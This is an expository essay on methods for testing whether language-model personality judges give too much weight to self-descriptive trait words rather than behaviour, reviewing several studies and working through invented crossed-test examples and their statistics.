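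Stated reasons are still useful as guesses to test. GPT-4o-mini called one student extraverted and cited the student's enjoyment of sports and time with friends and family. Under the ordinary prompt, it mentioned sports or fitness in 14 explanations for correct labels of high extraversion and in 14 for incorrect ones. To test whether mentioning sports affects the label, a researcher could replace the sports with a solitary hobby, leave the rest of the post unchanged, and ask the judge again.

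## Experiments that change the behavior a judge sees

If a judge scores what an author does, its scores should change when the behavior changes. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* They gave each judge a personality profile, a line of dialogue and a reply, and asked how consistent the reply was with the profile. A profile might describe the speaker as highly agreeable, meaning warm, cooperative and keen to keep the peace. Matching a reply to a named trait is slightly different from scoring Dana or Marcus on a scale, but both tasks require the judge to recognize a trait in what someone writes.

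### Easy and hard mismatches

The replies come from Big5-CHAT, a collection of dialogues with separate replies for the high and low levels of each Big Five trait. In one dialogue, Kevion congratulates Eesha on finishing a book that he helped her with. The highly agreeable Eesha thanks him at length and tells him, "Your selflessness and kindness inspire me to be a better person." The highly extraverted Eesha also thanks him, then says she is taking him out for dinner and drinks that night.

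Li and colleagues turned such replies into mismatches, some easy to spot and some hard.

| Set | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The profile switches to the opposite level of the same trait | A reply for high openness, with a profile of low openness |
| Hard | The profile switches to a different trait | The agreeable thank-you, with a profile of high neuroticism |
| Hard | The reply switches to one for a different trait | The dinner invitation, with a profile of high agreeableness |

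A hard negative is a plausible response that researchers have labeled as not fitting the target personality. Only the dinner invitation row changes what the speaker does. In the other two rows, the reply stays the same and the judge sees a new profile, so much of this experiment changes the question put to the judge instead of the behavior.

The replies can also contain trait words. The agreeable Eesha says "kindness," although the word describes Kevion, and the Eesha with high openness has an idea for "something creative." A judge that only looked for words related to the profile could get both cases right. It might do better on the dinner example than a judge that looked at acts, because buying a friend dinner is kind.

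### Splitting the judgment into three parts

Li and colleagues suspect that judges who give one overall score are too generous to fluent, helpful replies. Their alternative, PRISM, divides the judgment into three dimensions based on systemic functional linguistics, a theory of how people use language in social settings:

- Task framing is the goal or activity that the reply emphasizes.
- Interpersonal stance is how the speaker relates to the other person.
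- Linguistic style is the speaker's characteristic way of wording things.

For each dimension, a model considers three labels. If the profile is agreeable, the labels for interpersonal stance are roughly "warm and accommodating" (A), "mixed or unclear" (B) and "blunt or hard-edged" (C). PRISM takes the model's log-probability s for each label and computes the share that goes to A:

q(A) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)) + exp(s(C))].

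The final score is the average of this share over the three dimensions. As an invented example, suppose the log-probabilities for stance are −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0. Then q(A) = .61 / (.61 + .22 + .05) = .69. If task framing gets .90 and style gets .60, the reply's final score is (.90 + .69 + .60) / 3 = .73.

PRISM makes a model consider several aspects of a reply, but its labels still consist mostly of adjectives. A model could simply match the word "warm" in a reply to "warm" in label A.

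### How large is the drop?

Li and colleagues tested the judges on 1,000 groups from each set. Each group contains one matching case, plus one mismatch in the easy set or two in the hard set. A judge gets a group right if it scores the matching case above every mismatch. The pairwise score instead compares the matching case with one mismatch at a time and gives half credit for a tie. The table also includes human readers, who rated a sample of 50 groups per set.

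| Judge | Groups right, easy | Groups right, hard | Pairwise score, easy | Pairwise score, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one overall score | 97.0% | 44.6% | 98.5 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.4, told to consider the three dimensions first | 97.0% | 46.6% | 98.5 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5, one overall score | 77.8% | 36.5% | 85.9 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 with PRISM | 97.6% | 68.2% | 97.6 | 80.9 |
| Human readers | 98.0% | 75.0% | 99.6 | 90.5 |

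The percentages of groups exaggerate two differences. They make GPT-5.4 seem to go from near-perfect to poor, and they make a weaker model with PRISM seem to beat it easily.

A judge that ordered the cases at random would get half of the easy groups right but only a third of the hard ones. If it instead gave random whole-number scores from 1 to 5, ties would lower these figures to 40% and 24%. Chance alone therefore produces a gap of about 16 points between the sets, but GPT-5.4's gap is 52 points.

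Ties matter more. GPT-5.4 could give only whole-number scores, and a tie for first place counts as a failure. The two measures together show that it must have tied often. Without ties, GPT-5.4 could do no better in the groups it got wrong than to beat one mismatch and lose to the other, which earns half credit. Its pairwise score would then be at most

44.6 + 55.4 / 2 = 72.3.

Its actual score was 78.9. Beating one mismatch and tying with the other earns three quarters of the credit, a quarter more than a win and a loss. The share of groups with that result must therefore be at least

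(78.9 − 72.3) / .25 = 26.4%.

In at least a quarter of the hard groups, GPT-5.4 gave the matching case and one mismatch the same top score. If we broke all its ties at random, it would get between about 58% and 67% of the hard groups right, compared with 68.2% for PRISM, which rarely ties because it averages probabilities.

The pairwise scores of PRISM and GPT-5.4 differ by only two points on the hard set. When Li and colleagues compared every matching case with every mismatch across all the groups, GPT-5.4 scored 78.0 and PRISM 76.0. PRISM's nine-point improvement over plain Qwen in the pairwise score is better evidence for the method, because both use the same model. Some of that gain may still come from finer scores. Li and colleagues could check this by averaging the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the plain judge gives each one, as Geng and colleagues did on their scale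 from 0 to 100.

### What human readers saw

Some labels in the hard set are doubtful because a response that expresses one trait may also fit another. Li and colleagues argue that a swapped reply is inconsistent with the profile by construction, but a person can be both extraverted and agreeable, and Eesha's dinner invitation suits either trait.

To check the labels, three graduate students in language technology rated the sample of 50 groups per set on the same five-point scale. In the hard set, they gave matching cases an average of 4.21 and mismatches 2.24, so most of the labels make sense to readers. Mismatches in the easy set averaged only 1.48. The students also agreed less about the hard set (.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than about the easy one (.69). Both results suggest that some hard mismatches partly fit the profile.

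The human figure of 75% is hard to compare with GPT-5.4's 44.6%. It would mean getting 37.5 of 50 groups right, so either ties earned half credit or the figure is rounded. The pairwise scores are a fairer comparison. Human readers scored 9 points lower on the hard set than on the easy set, and GPT-5.4 scored nearly 20 points lower. With only 50 groups, the human score of 90.5 could easily be off by six to eight points, and GPT-5.4 judged a different and larger sample. Still, the 12-point difference on the hard set is probably too large to be chance. GPT-5.4 seems to be worse than people at telling which of two traits a reply expresses, though not nearly as bad as it looks from the 44.6% figure.

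Li and colleagues also used a third set, Social-Persona, which keeps the profile the same and changes only the reply. One profile describes Pinocchio as innocent, naive and adventurous. In the matching reply, he insists that ordinary deer and birds are magical in their own way. One of three mismatched replies calls watching wildlife "a serene experience." GPT-5.4's pairwise score on this set was 92.5, much closer to the readers' 96.9. So GPT-5.4 does fairly well when every mismatch changes what the speaker says. But the replies differ in tone as well as conduct, and GPT-5.4 was presumably trained on examples of how Pinocchio talks.

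The results for single dimensions raise the same difficulty. When Qwen used only one dimension, it got 61% of the hard groups right with task framing, 62% with stance and 62% with style. If the replies differed mainly in behavior, a judge that attends only to wording should do worse. The similar scores suggest that wording and behavior vary together in this material, as they do in most real writing. The experiment can therefore show that a judge distinguishes agreeable replies from extraverted ones, but not whether it does so by noticing behavior or wording.

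### Adding trait words without changing the behavior

To measure the effect of a trait word, a researcher has to add or remove the word without changing the behavior. Harbison and Goel masked words of both kinds, Bhandarkar and colleagues deleted whole passages, and Li and colleagues swapped profiles and replies. None of these experiments isolates the effect of a trait word on a personality judge, so they give no direct estimate of how many points Dana gains by calling herself organized.

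In a keyword-insertion test, a researcher adds a word that the judge's instructions reward to a text, without changing anything else, and compares the scores before and after. The method can also be used outside personality judgments. For example, if the instructions for grading essays reward originality, a researcher could add the phrase "my original argument" to an ordinary essay and see whether its grade rises.

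A researcher needs to test more than one added sentence, because any addition makes the text longer and may change its tone. The researcher could add the following sentences to Marcus's message, one at a time.

| Added sentence | What a higher score would suggest |
|---|---|
| "I am a very organized person." | The judge rewards the claim, the word, or just an extra sentence |
| "I am a very tall person." | The judge rewards extra length or any self-description |
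| "My sister is a very organized person." | The judge rewards the word even when it describes someone else |
| "I am not a very organized person." | The judge rewards the word even when the author denies the trait |
| "I am a very methodical person." | The judge rewards a claim in words that its instructions don't contain |

The effect of the claim is the increase for "organized" minus the increase for "tall." The last row tests whether this effect depends more on the claim's meaning or on its match with the judge's instructions. Nagao and colleagues told their judge that conscientious speakers are organized, but they didn't use the word "methodical." If "organized" raised their judge's score by 12 points and "methodical" by only 4, the match would probably matter more than the meaning. If both raised it by about 12, the judge would be responding mainly to what Marcus says about himself.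 The researcher could confirm an effect of the match by swapping the words in the instructions and checking whether the larger increase moves to "methodical."

### The crossed test

To compare the effect of a trait word with that of trait behavior, a researcher needs a crossed test, which varies both, rather than an insertion test. A crossed test uses four versions of each text, such as these openings of a message about the office move.

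| | No organized behavior | Organized behavior |
|---|---|---|
| **No trait word** | I sit on the second floor. The move is soon, and we should all talk about it. | I sit on the second floor. Priya, the quote by Tuesday. Tom, the floor plan by Thursday. |
| **Trait word** | I am a very organized person. The move is soon, and we should all talk about it. | I am a very organized person. Priya, the quote by Tuesday. Tom, the floor plan by Thursday. |

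The sentence about the second floor keeps the versions in each column the same length. The researcher then has a judge score each version separately, so that it can't compare them, and asks people to score the versions too. Each person should read only one version of a message, or they may guess what the test is about. Suppose the average scores, from 0 to 100, are as follows (all figures are invented):

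| Version | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 40 |
| Trait words only | 70 | 50 |
| Trait behavior only | 60 | 70 |
| Both | 85 | 85 |

The effect of the words is the average increase from adding them, once without the behavior and once with it. For the judge, this is

word effect = [(70 − 40) + (85 − 60)] / 2 = 27.5.

The effect of the acts is likewise the average increase from adding the behavior:

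act effect = [(60 − 40) + (85 − 70)] / 2 = 17.5.

For people, the same calculations give a word effect of [(50 − 40) + (85 − 70)] / 2 = 12.5 and an act effect of [(70 − 40) + (85 − 50)] / 2 = 32.5.

This judge gives trait words more than twice as much weight as people do, and gives acts only about half as much. Its ratings are still the same as people's when a message contains both or neither, so a researcher who tested only those two versions would find a perfect match. Many real texts are probably like those versions, since organized people may both act organized and say that they are.

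In this example, when the message already contains deadlines, the claim adds 25 points to the judge's score and 15 to people's. If the judge treated the claim only as a substitute for missing evidence, the claim would add little to a message with deadlines. The large increase is the kind of overweighting that matters for Marcus.

### Why the test needs human scores

The judge's word effect of 27.5 doesn't prove an error by itself, because a claim like Dana's is some evidence. Comparing it with the smaller act effect of 17.5 doesn't help much either, because the size of the act effect depends on which acts the researcher chose. The act effect would shrink if Marcus set one vague deadline and grow if he attached a schedule for the whole move. A researcher could therefore make the same judge look sensitive to words or to behavior by changing the examples.

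Human scores solve this problem because people read the same examples. The two effects always add up to the difference between the "both" and "neither" versions, which here is 45 points for the judge and 45 for people. Words account for 61% of that difference in the judge's scores and 28% in people's. These shares can be compared even if people use a narrower part of the scale than the judge does.

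Human readers could also give self-descriptions too much weight, so agreeing with them wouldn't prove that the judge is right. A better standard would require texts from real authors and records of how often those authors meet deadlines. Still, a judge that gives trait words twice as much weight as human readers do would clearly have a problem beyond ordinary human credulity.

One message about an office move isn't enough either, because a judge may respond unusually to a particular sentence. Suppose the word effect varies from one message to the next with a standard deviation of 15 points. To estimate the average to within 3 points with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about

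(1.96 × 15 / 3)² ≈ 96

messages, each in four versions. Judges are cheap to run, so the main cost would be the human readers.

### When the claim conflicts with the conduct

In the version with trait words only, the author does nothing that contradicts the claim. Dana's message is vague, but a charitable reader could assume that she has a plan and hasn't shared it. A stricter test adds a case where the claim and the conduct conflict:

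"I am a very organized person. Tom, did I already ask you for the floor plan? I've lost my list again, and I think the movers may have come last week."

Most readers would give this message a low score. Some might score it lower than the same message without the claim, because the author also seems to lack self-knowledge. Others might take the claim as a joke. A judge that scored it near 70 would be relying on the trait word despite strong evidence against it.

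With the figures assumed earlier, Dana's claim doubles the odds that she is organized, which moves a reader from 50% to 67%. Suppose that a disorganized person is eight times as likely as an organized one to lose the list and miss the movers. Given those events, the claim raises the odds that she is organized from 1 to 8 (11%) to 2 to 8 (20%). The claim should therefore add 9 points instead of 17, or fewer if the lost list makes it less believable.

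An experiment can also test the opposite conflict, in which Marcus writes, "I'm hopeless at this sort of thing," and then sends his usual list of names and dates. If the judge's score falls sharply, the judge is also overweighting negative trait words. Modest authors would then score lower than more boastful ones for equally good work.

### Keeping trait words out of test material

A crossed test fails if trait words slip into the versions that should have none. This happens easily because researchers often have a language model write the material and must tell it which trait they want. Several studies have developed rules that help prevent this, although none did so for a crossed test.

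Geng and colleagues controlled the situations that characters respond to. They gave a model the two poles of a scale, such as joyful and miserable, and asked for everyday scenarios in which people at each pole would act differently. A scenario could not mention either pole or naturally read as being "about" one of them. It also could not open with phrases such as "You feel...", which suggest how the character should respond. The responses expected from each pole had to be equally easy and acceptable. A second model checked each scenario, and the researchers dropped any that still failed after three rewrites.

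These rules cover the situation but not the response. Qwen's instructions named the trait, so Qwen could have used the word in its response. The judge also saw the names of both poles. A crossed test would need to apply the same rules to the text that the judge scores.

Liu and colleagues came closer to this in their study of everyday choices. They distinguish a description of a person, such as liking to keep things orderly, from a way of acting, such as sorting loose papers into fixed places before starting work. They had a model write both options in each scenario from descriptions of ways of acting. An automatic check for label leakage then searched each scenario, including its options, for the trait's name and labels such as "risky" and "safe." If any scenario failed, the researchers regenerated the whole batch. They also reviewed the material by hand.

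This kind of check catches only the words on its list. A search for "organization" could miss "tidy," so a crossed test needs a much longer list that includes synonyms, opposites and related forms such as "organizer" and "organizing." Liu and colleagues also required each option to give a reason in the form "I prefer..." or "I'm drawn to..." An author who writes "I prefer to put everything in its place" avoids the trait word but is still describing themselves. That is acceptable in a study of choices, but in a crossed test it would make claims harder to distinguish from acts.

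Liu and colleagues warn that, without rules to prevent it, the less controlled option tends to turn into general laziness. Their instructions therefore say that this option cannot be lazy, careless or wrong, and that the more controlled one cannot be preachy or perfectionistic. A crossed test would face a similar problem if the message without organized behavior were badly written, because a judge might mark it down for quality. A better version would be clear and friendly but give no sign of who is doing what.

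Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, set a stricter rule for wording. They studied how people manage the emotions they show to others, and built 500 scenarios in which a person could hide a feeling, change it by thinking differently, or show it openly. The options had to convey the feeling through actions or bodily signs, without using emotion words. In one scenario, a person faces bullying at work while a new coworker watches. The option in which the person hides their fear describes a raised chin, a short laugh and hands that shake once against the desk.

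Each option also had to be a single sentence of 20 to 30 words, so that length couldn't reveal the answer. Saim and Jiang checked by hand that the options avoided emotion words and that readers could tell the strategies apart. Emotion words were still allowed in the situation, though, and the bullying scenario begins by saying that the narrator felt fear.

The same approach would work for most traits. "Tom is considerate" could become "Tom turned his music down when Priya picked up the phone." But some agreeable acts, such as thanking, apologizing and praising, are done with words, and it is hard to praise someone without using a trait word like "kind." Agreeableness is therefore a poor choice for a first crossed test. Conscientiousness is easier, because an author can set a deadline without using any word for being organized.

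Before using the material, a researcher could also check it with two groups of readers. One group would say whether the author claims to be organized, and the other would list what the author does. If the first group finds a claim in a version meant to show only behavior, that version needs rewriting.

### Coding acts before inferring traits

Another way to reduce the influence of trait words is to record an author's actions before naming any traits. Zhao and colleagues did this for AI agents with a method called A-B-D. A model read each step of an agent's work, along with the eight steps before it, and picked out up to three quotes, each of which had to be 3 to 15 words long and appear word for word in the step. The model then assigned each quote to one of 10 broad groups, such as planning, retrieval or executing, and to one of 46 more specific actions. This produced about 1.9 million quotes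 from 947,383 steps. Zhao and colleagues named the traits only after analyzing the patterns in these labels.

For the messages about the office move, a researcher could use a simpler set of labels.

| Author | Quote | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | "get me the movers' quote by Tuesday" | Assigns a task with a deadline |
| Marcus | "the floor plan is yours, due Thursday noon" | Assigns a task with a deadline |
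| Marcus | "I still don't have last week's parking list" | Follows up on a late task |
| Marcus | "I'll ring you at three" | Commits to a specific time |
| Dana | "I am a very organized person" | Describes herself |
| Dana | "We should work out who does what at some point" | Postpones a decision |

A second judge could then score each author from the right-hand column alone. Dana's claim would still count as a self-description, but the column wouldn't name the trait she had claimed, so the word "organized" couldn't raise her score. If she scored 65 on her full message and 30 on the list of acts alone, much of the difference would probably come from her wording. Some could come from her friendly tone, which the list leaves out.

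Requiring exact quotes prevents a model from inventing evidence and lets a person check every label, but it doesn't ensure that the labels are right. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's labels with one person's on 56 steps and found weak agreement, with a kappa of .30 across all the groups. The person found planning in 11 steps and the model found it in 22, with a kappa of .22. The person found memory in 13 steps, and the model found it in none. The sample is small and a second person might have disagreed with the first, but errors like these would carry over into any trait score based on the labels.

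A-B-D also allows only one label per quote, though a step can have several. This is a milder form of the one-label problem that Romer and Revelle found in older studies of human behavior. Allowing several labels per quote would avoid it.

Trait words could still influence the coding. A model that has just read "I am a very organized person" might be more willing to label Dana's next sentence as planning, even though it shows her putting the planning off. To prevent this, a researcher could remove self-descriptions before coding, or have the model code each sentence without seeing the others. But coding sentences separately removes context the model may need. Without knowing about the parking list, it could mistake "I'll ring you at three" for a friendly call.

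## How far agreement with human raters answers the worry

Until someone runs a crossed test, the best evidence for language-model judges is that their scores often agree with people's, and several studies have found the agreement to be close. If the judges gave far too much weight to trait words, we might expect the scores to differ more.

### The case for the judges

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven commercial models score people's Big Five traits from ordinary speech. One sample said whatever came to mind, and the other kept short daily video diaries. The models had no special training for the task, but their scores agreed with self-reports about as well as other people's ratings usually do, or better. Averaging the seven models' scores gave the closest agreement. The scores also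 helped predict people's daily behavior and mental health.

This agreement is impressive because people rarely describe their day in trait words. A judge usually has to infer traits from events, such as a late bus or an argument with a brother.

The approach also seems to work for symptoms of mental illness. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, models' ratings based on a few minutes of audio correlated .42 on average with self-reports. Earlier research found correlations of .43 to .45 between self-reports and ratings by informants, such as friends and relatives. The models' ratings of each kind of problem also matched self-reports of that problem better than self-reports of other problems. Ratings based only on how unhappy someone sounded would be unlikely to show this pattern.

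Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, compared judges directly with human experts. They changed a model's personality by adding a trait vector, much like those Geng and colleagues computed, to its activations as it wrote. They did this for ten trait poles, such as outgoing and careless, at four strengths ranging from suppressing the trait to boosting it strongly. The model answered five questions at each strength, for 20 responses per pole and 200 in total.

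Three experts rated every response from 1 to 5, without knowing the strength or seeing anyone else's ratings. For the inventive, consistent, dependable, careless and outgoing poles, the correlations between GPT-4.1-mini's scores and the experts' average ranged from .88 to .94 (mean .91). Its average score for each of these poles was within .07 points of the experts'.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked their judge by showing people pairs of texts and recording how often they agreed with the judge about which text showed more of a trait.

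| Trait | First person agreed with the judge | Second person agreed with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Sycophantic | 27 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Impolite | 28 of 30 | 37 of 38 |
| Humorous | 26 of 30 | 79 of 92 |
| All four | 109 of 120 (91%) | 173 of 190 (91%) |

Some of this material tests whether a judge recognizes conduct. In one evil response, the speaker advises someone who found a neighbor's wallet to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. The advice contains no word like "evil" or "cruel," so a judge that scores it high for evil can't be relying on a trait word.

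Geng and colleagues' judge agreed with human raters nearly as often as the raters agreed with one another (73% against 76%). The raters didn't know which pole of the trait Qwen had been told to act out, and they could answer "hard to tell." With only 100 responses, the three-point gap could easily be chance, so the judge did about as well as another person would have.

Together, these results make it very unlikely that judges only count trait words. But a judge can recognize behavior and still give trait words too much weight, and agreement with human raters is much less informative about whether that happens.

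### Pairs that are easy to order

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used only pairs in which the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. When scores differ by more than 50 points, one text usually shows the trait clearly and the other doesn't. This check can catch a judge that is badly wrong, but it doesn't test the judge on pairs with closer scores.

For example, the four messages in the crossed test form six pairs, and the invented scores from the judge and from people put five of them in the same order. In the sixth pair, the judge rates the author who claims to be organized above the one who sets deadlines (70 to 60), while people rate them the other way around (50 to 70).

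The judge's scores for those two messages are only 10 points apart, the smallest gap of the six pairs. If a researcher kept only pairs with a gap of at least 40 points, the only pair left would be the message with neither trait words nor organized behavior (40) and the message with both (85). The judge would then agree perfectly with human raters, even though it gives trait words more than twice as much weight as people do.

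Human raters disagreed with Moskvoretskii and colleagues' judge about one time in eleven, even on the easy pairs. They disagreed more often about humor, perhaps because people differ over what is funny. Moskvoretskii and colleagues warn that the judge may have "systematic preferences about how a trait should be expressed." A preference for explicit self-description would be one example.

### Strong steering and high correlations

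The correlations in PERSONA have a similar weakness, because the four strengths produced very different texts. On a separate set of questions, GPT-4.1-mini's average score for outgoing speakers rose from 23 out of 100 at the lowest strength to 45, 85 and 98. Any competent reader would notice most of that change, which is enough to produce a high correlation.

Suppose that a judge and the experts both give average ratings of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 to the four strengths. The variance of these averages is 1.25. Suppose also that among responses at the same strength, each set of ratings has a variance of .12, and that the judge's ratings there are completely unrelated to the experts'. The correlation across all the responses is still

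r = 1.25 / (1.25 + .12) = .91.

The judge in this example agrees with the experts only about how strongly the researchers steered the model. The real judge probably did better. For dependable speakers, its average score was already 93.5 without steering and hardly changed when the researchers boosted the trait, but its ratings still correlated .88 with the experts'. Part of that correlation could come from the lowest strength, where the average fell to 69. Reporting the correlation separately for each strength would help show whether it does, but five responses per pole at each strength are too few for a reliable answer.

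### Texts that display a trait on purpose

Most of these checks use texts that a model wrote to express a particular trait, and such texts may contain both the trait's name and the matching conduct. In one of the PERSONA dialogues, a food truck owner is supposed to sound overwhelmed. The steered reply includes the line "I am swamped here," along with mentions of a broken generator and a difficult health inspector. A judge could rate the reply correctly from the self-description or from the list of troubles.

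Texts like these also seem much easier to judge than ordinary writing. In *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026), models wrote life stories to match the trait profiles of real people. Other models then estimated the profiles from the stories, and their estimates correlated .75 on average with the originals.

Judges usually do much worse with what real people say and write:

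- Zhu (2025) gave four models 555 interviews, and no correlation with self-reported Big Five scores was higher than .27.
- In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro read two years of people's Facebook posts. The best correlations with self-reports ranged from .18 for neuroticism to .31 for openness, even after a correction for errors in the questionnaire.
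- In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, models without special training agreed with self-reports least well, and more customized models did better.

These results, and the weak correlations in LEX-EC, suggest that the findings of Wright and colleagues may not extend to every kind of text. The comparison with the life stories isn't quite fair, because each story is based only on a profile, while a real person's questionnaire answers reflect much that never comes up in an interview. But a judge's success with such stories is weak evidence that it will do well with real people.

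Mixing the four messages from the crossed test in realistic proportions shows how much a high correlation can hide. Suppose that 45% of texts contain both trait words and trait behavior, 45% contain neither, 5% contain only the words and 5% contain only the behavior. If the judge and people give the same scores as before, the covariance of their scores is about 450, and the variances are about 459 and 466. The correlation is then

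r = 450 / √(459 × 466) = .97.

This correlation is higher than any in PERSONA, yet the judge ranks Dana above Marcus and people do the opposite. In a set with equal numbers of all four messages, the correlation would fall to .79, which many researchers would still call good agreement.

### Habits that judges and people share

Human raters may rely on trait words too, and a judge that learned from human writing could have picked up the same habit. In the terms of the lens model, agreement between a judge and a rater depends on whether they use the same cues, regardless of whether the cues are valid. If the cues are uncorrelated and nothing else connects the two sets of ratings, then

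agreement = u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + ...,

where u is the judge's utilization of each cue and w is the human rater's.

Suppose a judge and a human rater both have a utilization of .70 for self-descriptions and .30 for deadlines. Their ratings correlate at .49 + .09 = .58. If a second judge and rater both have utilizations of .30 for self-descriptions and .70 for deadlines, their ratings also correlate at .58. The two judges agree equally well with their raters, but only the second relies mainly on what people do.

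Hedrih (2024), in *ChatGPT's assessments of public figures' personalities tend to agree with how people view them*, describes a study in which ChatGPT's ratings of public figures closely matched people's. The match weakened somewhat when the researchers controlled for the figures' likeability and demographics, so part of the agreement probably came from a shared tendency to credit likeable people with good traits.

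Agreement between two models is even weaker evidence. Nagao and colleagues had a second model score their English dialogues, and its scores correlated with the first model's, from .50 for agreeableness to .90 for neuroticism. They point out that this doesn't show that people would give the same scores. The averages that worked best for Wright and colleagues may still be biased. Averaging seven models cancels errors that differ from model to model, but if all seven overweight trait words, their average will too.

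A judge's habit doesn't have to involve trait words either. When the speakers in Nagao and colleagues' study were chatting casually, their style explained about 64% of the variation in judged conscientiousness, while whether the prompt called them organized and thorough explained about 7%. A rational style raised the scores and an emotional one lowered them. This is evidence against the idea that the judge mainly looks for words from the speaker's instructions, but it also suggests that the judge can mistake a calm, reasoned tone for organization. Human readers might make the same mistake, but none scored these dialogues.

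Whether a shared habit is a problem depends on what the scores are for. Nagao and colleagues want to know how a speaker comes across. If most readers believe Dana when she says she is organized, she does come across as organized, and a judge that gives her a high score is right. But a manager deciding who should run the office move needs to know what Dana will do, and the readers' agreement wouldn't help much with that.

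### Agreement with self-reports

Wright and colleagues used self-reports as their standard, which raises a different problem. If Dana says in a diary that she is organized, she will probably say much the same on a questionnaire. A judge that relies on this statement will match her questionnaire answers whether or not she meets her deadlines.

We can work out the effect for the two invented judges above. Suppose calling oneself organized correlates .40 with self-reported conscientiousness and .10 with recorded conduct, and setting deadlines correlates .20 with the self-report and .50 with conduct.

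| Correlation of the judge's scores with | Judge that relies mainly on self-descriptions | Judge that relies mainly on deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| A human rater with the same habits | .58 | .58 |
| Self-reports | .34 | .26 |
| Recorded conduct | .22 | .38 |

A researcher who chose between these judges by their agreement with self-reports would pick the one that is worse at predicting conduct.

Wright and colleagues' task may also encourage models to rely on self-descriptions. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell what kind of person you are*, the models answered personality questions "the way each person would." To predict Dana's answers, a model should pay close attention to how she describes herself, even if her descriptions seem doubtful. Predicting her answers is a different task from judging how organized she is.

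The university's announcement claims that models can predict personality at least as accurately as "those closest to you," but it acknowledges that the study, which included just over 160 people, did not test the models against friends or family. The comparison is instead with typical figures for how well other people's ratings match self-reports. Those figures are also a poor measure of how well friends know someone. *Knowing Me, Knowing You* found that other people's ratings help predict behavior in ways that self-ratings don't. For example, a colleague who has watched Dana miss three deadlines may disagree with her self-rating because the colleague's rating is more accurate.

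Nagao and colleagues cite Wright and colleagues as evidence that models' ratings can stand in for human judgments of how a speaker comes across. They acknowledge that their own setting is different, but the difference is large. If a judge's ratings of Dana match her ratings of herself, that doesn't show that they match other readers' ratings of her.

The predictions of daily behavior and mental health are better evidence, because they go beyond a personality questionnaire. Some concerned whether people had received a diagnosis or sought treatment, which is closer to a fact about their lives than a rating. But someone who says in a diary that they are anxious may well have sought treatment for anxiety, so a judge could make some of these predictions from self-descriptions. According to the announcement, researchers don't yet know whether models and people rely on the same signals.

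### Comparing scores where words and acts diverge

To find out whether model judges overweight trait words, researchers need human and model scores for texts in which the trait words and the behavior suggest different levels of the trait. The simplest test uses pairs like Dana and Marcus, where one writer claims the trait without showing it and the other shows it without claiming it. Human raters and the model each say which writer has more of the trait.

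Suppose that people choose the author who shows the trait in 80% of pairs and the judge does so in 50%. To estimate this difference to within 10 points with 95% confidence, a researcher who collects one human answer per pair needs about

(1.96 / .10)² × (.80 × .20 + .50 × .50) ≈ 158

pairs. That is fewer than the 190 that one person rated for Moskvoretskii and colleagues, so the cost would be modest. If the judge chose the same authors as people in nearly all these pairs, we could be fairly confident that it doesn't trust self-descriptions more than people do.

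Feng and colleagues already have expert and model ratings for the same 200 responses. Researchers could mark which responses contain a trait word and which contain trait behavior, then subtract the experts' rating from the judge's for each response. In the invented crossed test, this difference is +20 for the message with only trait words, −10 for the one with only trait behavior, and zero for the other two. A similar pattern in the real ratings would suggest that the judge overweights trait words, even if the overall correlation were .91. The main risk is that too few of the 200 responses contain trait words without trait behavior, or the reverse.

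The diaries that Wright and colleagues collected would let a researcher check the models' scores against something other than human opinion. The researcher could remove every sentence in which speakers describe their own character and have the models score the rest. For comparison, the researcher would also need to have the models score the diaries with other sentences of the same length removed instead. If removing the self-descriptions sharply reduced agreement with self-reports but the scores predicted daily behavior as well as before, the models had probably been using the self-descriptions mainly to predict how people would fill in the questionnaire.
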